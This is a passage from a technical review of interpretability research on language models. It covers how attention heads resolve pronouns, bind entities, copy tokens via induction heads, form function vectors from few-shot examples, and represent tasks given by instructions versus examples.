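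Trinley and colleagues then asked how the three combine. Their mixture model gives each candidate pronoun $a$ a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=s\}.$$

Here $g$, $r$ and $s$ are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. Each indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With illustrative weights of 0.5 for binding, 2 for recency and 1 for stereotype, the probabilities for the technician text are 14 per cent for "they", 63 per cent for "she" and 23 per cent for "he". If the customer is "he" instead, the probability of "he" rises to 88 per cent with the same weights, because recency and stereotype now both predict it.

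The paper reports that this mixture explains 91 to 99.5 per cent of the models' behaviour. Those figures measure how similar the predicted and actual probabilities are (Jensen–Shannon similarity, where 1 means identical), not how often the mixture picks the right pronoun. High scores are easy to get on this scale, since binding alone scores between 0.70 and 0.98. Dropping binding from the mixture changed the score by at most 0.024 and improved the fit in two models. The fit used patches of whole vectors, so it does not test the directions that DAS found.

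Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding contributes little, but this is hard to reconcile with how well some of the models do. When the text also mentioned a customer, Gemma-2-9B still chose correctly 89 per cent of the time for "he", 71 per cent for "she" and 81 per cent for "they". The customer's pronoun always differs from the right answer, and "they" was not this model's stereotype for any occupation. Recency and stereotype cannot explain that result, so the model must be using some form of binding.

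### Two copying routes

Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy individual tokens, while others copy whole words as concepts. Trinley and colleagues looked for both kinds to learn which heads bring the pronoun to the blank. Concept copying would retrieve the pronoun associated with the occupation, whether that association came from the text or from training, while token copying would repeat the most recent pronoun.

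To find the concept-copying heads, the researchers reversed the order of the technician's and the customer's sentences and copied each head's output at the final position from one version to the other. They then zeroed the highest-ranked heads together on 50 new texts. Zeroing 11 concept-copying heads cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-1B and from 0.80 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-7B, while zeroing 11 random heads lowered it by at most 0.07. But in Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the concept-copying heads lowered accuracy by only 0.04.

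Token copying seemed to involve many heads with small effects. Removing 72 of them lowered OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44, while removing 72 random heads lowered it by 0.22. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, zeroing a single token-copying head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Trinley and colleagues infer that the two routes compete, so that weakening one lets the other determine the answer. This inference needs more support, because the technician's sentence comes last in their printed example for this test, so the latest pronoun is also the right one.

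If the same attention heads copy concepts for both binding and stereotype, that would explain why DAS could not separate the two. Those heads could promote "they" because the text linked it to the technician, or "he" because the model learned that link in training.

### One person or two

Earlier words also affect whether the next pronoun is singular or plural. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model is likely to continue with "them". If "bike" replaces "sister", the natural continuation is "her". *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) traced this difference through Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers.

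They first measured the preference on about 350 prompts, using a regression to estimate the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one. The estimate was 0.33 for "Mary and David", 0.13 for "Mary and her brother" and −0.53 for "Mary and her bike". Changing "Mary and David" to "Mary with David" lowered the estimate to −0.34. People show similar preferences in psycholinguistic experiments.

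Dang and colleagues then copied activations from the "bike" text into the "sister" text and looked for heads whose replacement made "them" less likely. They describe three groups, and the attention in two of them differs clearly between the texts:

| Heads | "her sister" | "her bike" |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun interpretation (layer 13) | "her" attends to "Mary", "he" to "John" | no contrast reported |
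| Plurality formation (layer 17) | "at" attends to the whole phrase | "at" attends only as far as "her" |
| Pronoun selection (layer 23) | "at" attends to "Mary" and, more strongly, "sister" | "at" attends mainly to "Mary" |

In the two selection heads, extra attention to the second noun was associated with a higher probability of the plural (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77).

Patching the selection heads' queries at "at" had no effect, but patching their keys and values at the second noun sharply reduced the probability of "them". The queries are therefore effectively the same in both texts, but "sister" and "bike" match them differently and contain different content. In the banana example, by contrast, changing features in the queries was enough to move attention from one group of heads to another.

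As far as patching between two such similar texts can detect, the change is in the strength and signal of the same heads. The groups' names are based largely on attention patterns, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence that attention patterns alone do not reliably show what a model's answer depends on. Dang and colleagues did not examine the MLPs closely and leave open whether the circuit is used only for pronouns. They found similar attention patterns in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium.

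### Grammatical and contextual cues in masked models

An earlier experiment, reported by Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, found a larger difference in which heads took part. It used masked models, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. In one sentence, Paul tried to call George, but someone "wasn't successful" or "wasn't available". "Successful" points to Paul and "available" to George, and a reader needs to know something about phone calls to see why. In the version that relies on grammar, "they" tried to call George, the final adjective is hidden, and the verb is "weren't" or "wasn't", so the verb alone shows who is meant.

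The main model was the largest version of ALBERT, with 12 layers and 64 heads. It chose correctly for both sentences in 31.5 per cent of the contextual pairs and 88.5 per cent of the grammatical ones. Yamakoshi and colleagues analysed pairs that it got right in both versions by swapping activations between each pair's two sentences.

In the contextual version, 23 of the 64 heads had a significant effect at some layer and position. Heads 8 and 11 moved information from the deciding word to other parts of the sentence, such as a comma. Heads 45 and 53 moved it to the two names, and in the last layer head 60 attended from the hidden word to one of those names. In the grammatical version, information went more directly from the verb to the hidden word, where the swaps had their largest effects from about layer 7 on.

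Head 8 took part in both. In an example sentence with the grammatical cue, it mainly moved information from the verb to the hidden word. ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, so the same head can do different things at different depths. "Different heads at different layers" is therefore a weaker claim than it would be in most models. Yamakoshi and colleagues call the pattern highly exploratory and note that their method can miss backup heads.

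### Retrieval by position, by name and by pointer

Linking a technician to "they" is a case of entity binding, which lets a model track which things in a text belong together. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Feng and Steinhardt (2023) first suggested that models tag related entities with a shared "binding ID". Later researchers found that the tags often encode order, so a model looks up "the second pair" rather than a particular name.

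Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order is only part of the explanation. Take a text in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. What the model says next shows what the vector carried:

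| Mechanism | Content of the copied vector | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the copy has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is needed because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the model reads "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet reached "tea", so the vector at "Tim" can't record the drink. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can instead use a pointer to "Tim" that the vector at "tea" received from the earlier word. To check that the vector held a pointer rather than the answer, the team replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which does not appear in the first text. The model did not answer "cod". When the team applied the same patch one layer later, after retrieval had begun, the model did answer "cod".

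With 20 pairs or triples in the text, the model relied almost entirely on position for answers near the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for about 20 per cent of answers, and the other mechanisms mattered more. Many wrong answers there came from neighbouring groups. The model relied mostly on the name when the answer came last in its group, and mostly on the pointer when it came first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

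*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) attributes the weakness in the middle to crowding among the model's internal addresses for facts, which makes neighbouring addresses hard to tell apart.

The balance also depends on how a model represents position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied the same test to 22 models. Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, position accounted for 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B but only 22 per cent in Gemma-4 2B. Models that encode position the same way at every layer relied on position more than models that vary the method between layers, so training sets part of the balance before the model reads any prompt.

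These effects don't require the model to keep a lasting record of which pronoun goes with which person. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), two objects each had a real colour and a colour in a painting. Probes at one object's token read its own colours only slightly better than the other object's, and the advantage vanished within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the model re-reads the link between object and colour from its source when a question requires it. If pronouns work the same way, the customer's "she" does not overwrite the technician's "they", and the two compete when the model reaches the blank.

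### Does context select a mechanism or change the mixture?

Context might switch one mechanism on and the others off, or all of them might contribute every time by different amounts. Two common ways of reporting results make it hard to tell which is happening.

Counting only the highest-scoring answer makes a model that combines two mechanisms look as if it selects one of them. If position gives one answer a score of 2.0 and the name gives another a score of 1.9, the output counts as positional, although both mechanisms contributed almost equally. Enouen and Galhotra's percentages are based on counts of this kind.

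Averaging over many runs can make it look as if each run combined several mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the three mechanisms to the model's probabilities, with a positional signal that spreads out in the middle of the list. The sum's average similarity to the real probabilities was 0.95, compared with about 0.76 for the spread-out positional signal alone and 0.44 for a version that allowed only the exact position. But each set of probabilities was an average over 150 patches. If half the runs had used only position and the other half only the name, the average would look much the same as if every run had used both.

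Li and colleagues looked directly for a boundary between inputs that the positional account explains well and inputs that it explains poorly. With ten groups in the text, the account worked well for the first three and the last, and poorly for the other six. Features inside the model were better than the group's place in the list at predicting which inputs the account would fit. This could mean that the model switches mechanism, but a method that sorts inputs into two categories can also find a boundary where the change is gradual.

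When Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that the name or pointer had nothing to match in the first, the model relied on position instead, and its answers were scattered around the right place. The positional signal was therefore available even where another mechanism would normally have determined the answer. The mechanisms also affect one another. A name gains influence when it is close to the indicated position, while position loses influence, and a name close to the pointer's target loses influence.

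The evidence favours several mechanisms working together to retrieve bound entities, weighted by the entities' positions. The evidence for pronouns is weaker but also favours several mechanisms. Recency is a distinct signal that competes with at least one other, but the experiments have not shown whether binding and stereotype are two mechanisms or one that carries different information. The masked-model study provides the best evidence that changing the cue can involve different heads, although head 8 served both cues. All of these results come from short, artificial texts. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) points out that longer passages require a model to track several relations for each entity, which most of the binding experiments did not test.

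## Which heads turn examples in the prompt into a task?

Suppose a prompt reads "France Paris, Kenya Nairobi, Peru Lima, Norway". A capable model continues with "Oslo", which no head can copy from the prompt because the word doesn't appear there. The examples establish a task, naming a country's capital, and the model applies it to Norway using what it learned in training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call a prompt with a handful of examples a few-shot prompt. They have proposed two kinds of attention head as the main mechanism: induction heads, which copy from earlier text, and function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task.

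### How an induction head copies

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The text "Kenya Nairobi Peru Lima Kenya" can serve as an example, with each name treated as one token.

1. At "Nairobi", the previous-token head attends to "Kenya" and adds that information to the residual stream. The vector at "Nairobi" now records both the word itself and its predecessor.
2. At the second "Kenya", the induction head forms a query that matches any position whose predecessor was "Kenya".
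3. The key at "Nairobi" carries that record, so the head puts most of its attention there.
4. The head copies "Nairobi" into the stream at the second "Kenya", which makes "Nairobi" more likely to come next.

The previous-token head thus affects the induction head through the induction head's keys. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur together in ordinary text. So researchers find induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens followed by a copy of the same string, and measuring how much each head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token.

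Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) claimed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads drive most in-context learning. They proposed that large models also contain fuzzy versions, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. A fuzzy head would partly match "Norway" with "Kenya" and promote a word of the same kind as "Nairobi".

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads formed during the same short period in which the models gained most of their ability to use context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. But the researchers had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning only in small models without MLPs, and their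 evidence for large models was correlational.

### Choosing between two successors

The basic rule doesn't determine which word to predict when a token has had two different successors. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tests this case with a text that links San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then mentions the Alamo again and stops at "San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in layer 2 attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio". Across 32 prompts of this kind, the later head also tended to attend more to the correct word.

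To find out how the later heads do this, the team built sequences from chunks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in random order. Because "c" comes before "a" in one chunk and before "b" in another, a model can predict the next token only by using the tokens before "c". As the sequences went on, induction heads in later layers, but not those in earlier layers, came to attend to successors from the right type of chunk.

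Using probes, Saanum and colleagues identified other heads, which they call context matching heads. The outputs of these heads indicate whether the current chunk is of the same type as the one before it. One of them, in layer 13, always attends to the preceding token, like a simple previous-token head. When the team removed it, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost stopped favouring those from the right chunk.

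The head in layer 13 must therefore pass on more than the identity of one token. By that layer, the preceding token's vector can already contain information about earlier tokens, and the head can copy that information too. The induction head can then use it to distinguish two occurrences of the same token. The removal experiment is stronger evidence for this account than the probes, which tested only whether two neighbouring chunks matched.

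### From examples to a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry the task itself. For the task of naming capitals, their procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the capitals, as in "France Lima, Kenya Paris, Peru Nairobi, Norway". The examples no longer show the relation, so "Oslo" becomes less likely.
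3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of "Oslo" is that head's causal indirect effect.
4. Repeat this for every head, and average the effects over many prompts and tasks.
5. Take the heads with the largest average effects, and add together their average outputs on correct country–capital prompts. The sum is the function vector for this task.

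If $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt with correct answer $y$, and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, then

$$\mathrm{CIE}(h) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}\big) - P(y \mid \tilde p), \qquad v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. For instance, if restoring one head raises the probability of "Oslo" from 0.10 to 0.25, its causal indirect effect on that prompt is 0.15.

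Todd and colleagues built function vectors from 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. These heads attended mainly to the outputs of the examples, here the capitals. Across six tasks, adding function vectors to the residual stream on prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 70B. These results cover only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples.

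The vectors also worked outside the format that produced them. GPT-J almost never gave the opposite of a word when asked to complete a sentence about what the word means. With the antonym vector added, it did so in 46 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on the sentence.

The same function vector leads to "Oslo" after "Norway" and "Tokyo" after "Japan", so it does not contain the answer. It loses most of its effect when researchers add it in the late layers. These results suggest that the vector specifies the task and that later layers carry it out.

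### Few-shot accuracy and loss favour different heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each group was the top 2 per cent of heads on its measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the measures were correlated, and the function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

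This correlation could distort the results of an ablation study, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one type, they therefore kept any that ranked among the top heads of the other type. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

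With this control, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap widened as models grew. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

The result changes when in-context learning is measured as Olsson and colleagues defined it, as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. One likely reason is that names and phrases recur in long documents, so copying helps to predict later tokens even when the text contains no examples of a task. The country–capital prompt instead requires a word that has not yet appeared.

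Results broken down by position in the text fit this explanation. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that the damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off after the early part, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In a model that gained layers during training and another that runs some of its layers twice, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens. But function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy in both of these models and in the standard one.

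The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because researchers select them for their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on different tasks from those they used to test the models, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Tests on random strings may also miss the induction heads that copy whole words as concepts. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that these heads support tasks such as translating single words. When the researchers removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Feucht and colleagues argue that the concept heads may be more broadly relevant to in-context learning. The evidence against induction heads therefore applies most clearly to those that copy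 tokens.

The two mechanisms are also connected in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. These heads may instead keep their induction function and acquire others, which would spread their attention and lower their induction scores. Removing induction heads during training would show whether function-vector heads can develop without them.

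### Heads that look important

If strong induction heads cause good few-shot performance, training a model to form them should improve that performance. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They trained some models on ordinary text alone and others on ordinary text mixed with copying exercises, which they gradually phased out. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string. Both groups used the same amount of computation.

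In the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier when training included the exercises. But few-shot performance did not consistently improve, and at 1 billion parameters the model trained on ordinary text did best on tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, or an equal number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in score on the Todd tasks.

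| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | Copying exercises: induction heads removed | Copying exercises: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The models trained on copying depended less on their top induction heads, perhaps because they had formed spare ones. A head can therefore show a clear induction pattern without being necessary for few-shot performance. Only the two smaller model sizes support this, because at 1 billion parameters the model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest induction pattern. The results for the smallest models are noisy, since removing random heads produced a 17 per cent gain.

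Sabry and Belz found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, which seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's result. But they did not exclude induction heads that also carry function vectors, and their models were small.

Some heads that respond to the task make the right answer less likely. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave Pythia models four examples of a rule about pairs of numbers, such as "label the pair A if its sum exceeds 7, otherwise B". Among the heads whose effect depended on the examples' labels, "writers" raised the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other label's, and "cancellers" lowered it. In the model with 410 million parameters, removing eight writers lowered the log of this ratio by 0.25, and removing six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing all 14 left the average log ratio unchanged, so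 testing them only as a group might have led an experimenter to conclude that they had no effect.

Zeroing the cancellers improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across three models and two families of rules. Their role depended on the task, since a group of cancellers from one number task supported correct answers in an antonym task. However, the models did badly on these tasks, and the smallest chose the correct label only 54.6 per cent of the time on one family of rules. Cancellers may therefore matter less in tasks that a model has mastered.

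### How examples affect one another

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a function vector simply adds up what each example shows on its own. They controlled which positions in Gemma-2 2B could pass information to which others, and first stopped the examples from influencing one another. In the task of naming capitals, for instance, information could flow only from each country to its own capital, and from the capitals and the new country to the final position. The model kept at least 85 per cent of its normal accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60 per cent on capitalising words and naming capitals.

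Restoring links between examples recovered at least 90 per cent of the model's normal accuracy with ten examples. For naming capitals, links from each country to the next and from each capital to the next were enough. Information passes between the examples mainly in the lower half of the network. Heads in the middle and upper layers, including most of the function-vector heads, then gather it at the final position.

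Bakalova and colleagues swapped the contents of these links to find out what they carry. The links between capitals still worked when other cities replaced the originals, but not when unrelated words did, so they pass information about the expected kind of word to later examples. The links to the final position carry the relation itself, since mismatched pairs such as "France London" broke the task. For matching athletes with sports, however, mismatched pairs worked almost as well as correct ones, which helps explain why models can sometimes do a task even when the examples have wrong labels.

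Replacing the queries or keys in the gathering step with those from other valid prompts for the same task had almost no effect on accuracy. The step therefore does not work like induction, where a head should attend most to examples that resemble the new case.

Links between examples matter most when some examples are ambiguous. If the task is to give the past tense, "put put" fits both that task and copying. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model still scored 95 per cent. It scored only 56 per cent when no example could influence another, and most of its errors came from copying the input word.

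Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, traced this effect to attention. They let the final position read one example at a time and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector for the whole prompt:

$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

The average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, and adding the reconstructed vector to prompts without examples recovered most of the original's effect. But the weights changed when information could pass between the examples. In past-tense prompts where three of the ten examples were unambiguous, those three received 32 per cent of the function-vector heads' attention to examples when the examples were isolated, close to their share of the prompt. They received 61 per cent when information could pass between the examples.

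Context could also improve the function vector by changing the values that the heads copy. To separate the two effects, the team ran the model with and without links between examples, and combined queries and keys from one run with values from the other. Let $F(a,b)$ be the accuracy that the resulting function vector produces, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the linked run and 0 otherwise, and $b$ does the same for the values. The contribution of queries and keys is then

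$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big],$$

which averages the gain from changing them before and after the values. This contribution was usually larger and more consistently positive than that of the values, which sometimes made the function vector worse. On these tasks, earlier examples mainly affect how much weight later heads give to each example.

Sparse autoencoder features show the same process of turning examples into a task. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, studied Gemma-1 2B on prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". Task-detection features are active almost entirely on the outputs, where an example has just completed the task, while task-execution features are active mainly on the arrows, where the model must perform it. Removing the detection features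 reduced the activity of the matching execution features for most tasks, even with the attention patterns frozen.

The execution features are also active in ordinary prose. One for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. The examples in the prompt therefore activate features the model already uses elsewhere. This account is incomplete, because circuits of 500 features and other nodes recovered on average only about 60 per cent of the model's performance above the baseline. The analysis also left out the first ten of the 18 layers.

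### Do more examples bring in new heads?

A model may need several examples before it performs a task well. New heads might join the computation as examples accumulate, or the same heads might act more strongly. Wessel (2026) tested these possibilities in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, using patterns of three arbitrary words in which the third repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). The tests examined a three-stage circuit described in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Abstraction heads represent the words by their roles in the pattern, symbolic induction heads predict the next role, and retrieval heads find the word that fills it.

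Gemma 2-2B completed ABA patterns correctly 17 per cent of the time after one example and 99 per cent after ten. Each time the number of examples increased, at least four of the five most influential heads in the last two stages stayed the same, while the effect of the strongest symbolic induction head grew about eightfold overall. That growth alone is weak evidence, because when the model mostly fails to follow the rule, a head can have little measurable effect on it.

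Wessel used patching as a stronger test, copying the outputs of 16 symbolic induction and retrieval heads from a prompt with ten examples into one that contained only the unfinished pattern. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1 to 56 per cent. The model completed the same unfinished pattern with the first word or the second, depending on which rule the ten examples had followed. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs raised accuracy to just 18 per cent, so most of the effect did not come from inserting the answer directly.

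Adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent, but only to 13 per cent when Wessel also removed the retrieval heads. The vector supplies the rule, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to find the word. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, so the experiment shows how these heads respond to a strong signal but doesn't measure how strong the signal is in an ordinary prompt.

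Llama 3.1-8B showed the same stability, but the ranking of the leading heads changed more in Qwen 3-4B. These results suggest that adding examples strengthens the same heads rather than bringing in different ones, at least when the task is only to choose which of two words to repeat. The comparison between ABA and ABB would miss any heads that have the same function under both rules. The heads' effects also grew as Wessel added examples of puzzles in which "a b c" becomes "a b d", which cannot be solved by copying.

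## Do instructions and examples engage the same heads?

A user can ask a model for a capital city with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt", or with examples alone, such as "Japan Tokyo, Chile Santiago, France Paris, Egypt". Both prompts should lead to "Cairo", although "Egypt" is the only word they share. Across 50 simple tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 85 per cent after ten examples and 85 per cent after an instruction.

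A model can score equally well with instructions and examples while using different mechanisms for each. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found that models rely mostly on different heads for the two (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*), but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found heads that mostly serve both (*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*).

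### Function vectors from instructions

The usual search for function-vector heads starts by shuffling the answers in the examples, but an instruction contains no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced the instruction with text of about the same length that the model found about equally probable. They used three kinds of replacement:

- tokens sampled from the model, which mostly form gibberish
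- fragments of Wikipedia articles, such as "A major German defensive position"
- instructions for a different task, such as "English to German dictionary lookup"

A larger model wrote candidate instructions for each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best. They then scored every head the same way they had for examples. The highest-ranking heads were similar for all three kinds of replacement, so the researchers averaged the scores.

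The instruction function vector is the sum of the top 20 heads' average outputs. Adding it to prompts that contained only a question raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. It did little in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers added every vector a third of the way through the network, which seems to have been a poor depth for that model.

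The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 7 heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Two random lists of 20 would share less than one head on average, since these models have 672 and 1,024 heads. So the overlap is well above chance, but most of the heads differ.

The effects were also less concentrated for instructions. The top 20 heads for examples had an average effect two to five times that of the top 20 for instructions. This makes the overlap count harder to interpret, because if many heads have similar small effects, slight differences can decide which of them reach the top 20.

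### Crossing heads with activations

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors. They took the heads selected with instructions and summed those heads' average outputs on example prompts, then did the reverse. Both mixtures worked less well than the ordinary vectors, though the first did better than the second in most comparisons. Vectors built from the least important heads had no effect.

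The researchers conclude that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from examples and that example heads are less useful for instructions. Their evidence is the causal effect of each set of heads on both kinds of prompt, shown here in percentage points of probability.

| Model | Example prompts: example heads | Example prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: instruction heads | Instruction prompts: example heads |
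|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, instruction heads affect example prompts more than example heads affect instruction prompts. But the strongest heads also have much larger effects on example prompts than on instruction prompts. The asymmetry reverses when effects are measured relative to the best heads for each kind of prompt. Instruction heads have 16 to 25 per cent of the example heads' effect on example prompts, while example heads have 28 to 50 per cent of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts. The accuracy of the mixed vectors is better evidence for the original asymmetry, although stronger activations from example prompts could also explain it.

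Adding both function vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. In some models and tests this worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain came from a larger addition in much the same direction. Combining the two had a clearer advantage over the control when they tested vectors on the other kind of prompt.

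### What post-training adds

The OLMo-2 family is useful for studying post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, because its developers released a version from each stage. In the 7-billion-parameter model, function vectors from instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample responses, and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Function vectors from examples worked at every stage.

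The base model already scored 82 per cent with these instructions, and the final post-trained version scored 84 per cent. Post-training therefore changed performance much less than it changed how well a few heads' outputs could convey the task. Instruction vectors from post-trained models also improved the performance of several base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, but not those in the Llama-3.2 family.

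Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, examined an earlier stage of the computation in OLMo-2. They gave the model an animal's name with an instruction either to state the animal's colour or to say whether it can fly. They then replaced the instruction with a filler token and copied in residual stream vectors from the instruction's last token. These vectors helped restore the right answer, so the model had summarised the task before it processed the animal's name.

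Base models formed such summaries too. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that only instruction tuning enables the summaries to select the later pathway that answers the question. This seems too strong for simple tasks, since the base model reached 82 per cent and transferred vectors worked. Post-training may strengthen a selection process that base models already have.

### Switching off one kind of prompt

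If instructions and examples depend on different heads, it should be possible to disable one and leave the other working. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Causal Head Gating* by multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the gates $g$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{keep}}(g) - L_{\text{forget}}(g),$$

where each $L$ is the loss on one kind of prompt, with a further term that pushed unneeded gates towards zero. The gates thus learned to preserve correct answers for one kind and destroy them for the other. The team fitted them on five tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested them on a sixth.

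When gates were fitted to preserve performance with examples and remove it with instructions, accuracy at forming plurals fell from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 to 0 per cent with instructions. Fitting gates to do the reverse worked less well, because accuracy fell to 0 with examples but also from 98 to 21 per cent with instructions. Of the six tasks, gates meant to preserve performance with examples did so on four, and gates meant to preserve it with instructions did so on three, including naming capitals.

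This is causal evidence for some separation, and it does not depend on a list of top heads. But Nam and colleagues compared prompts containing ten examples with prompts containing an instruction and one example, not an instruction alone. Because the gates were trained to find a separation, the result shows that one is possible but not that the two sets of heads work separately in an ordinary run. The losses on some tasks suggest that the heads that carry out a task overlap with those that identify it.

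### Heads whose outputs name the task

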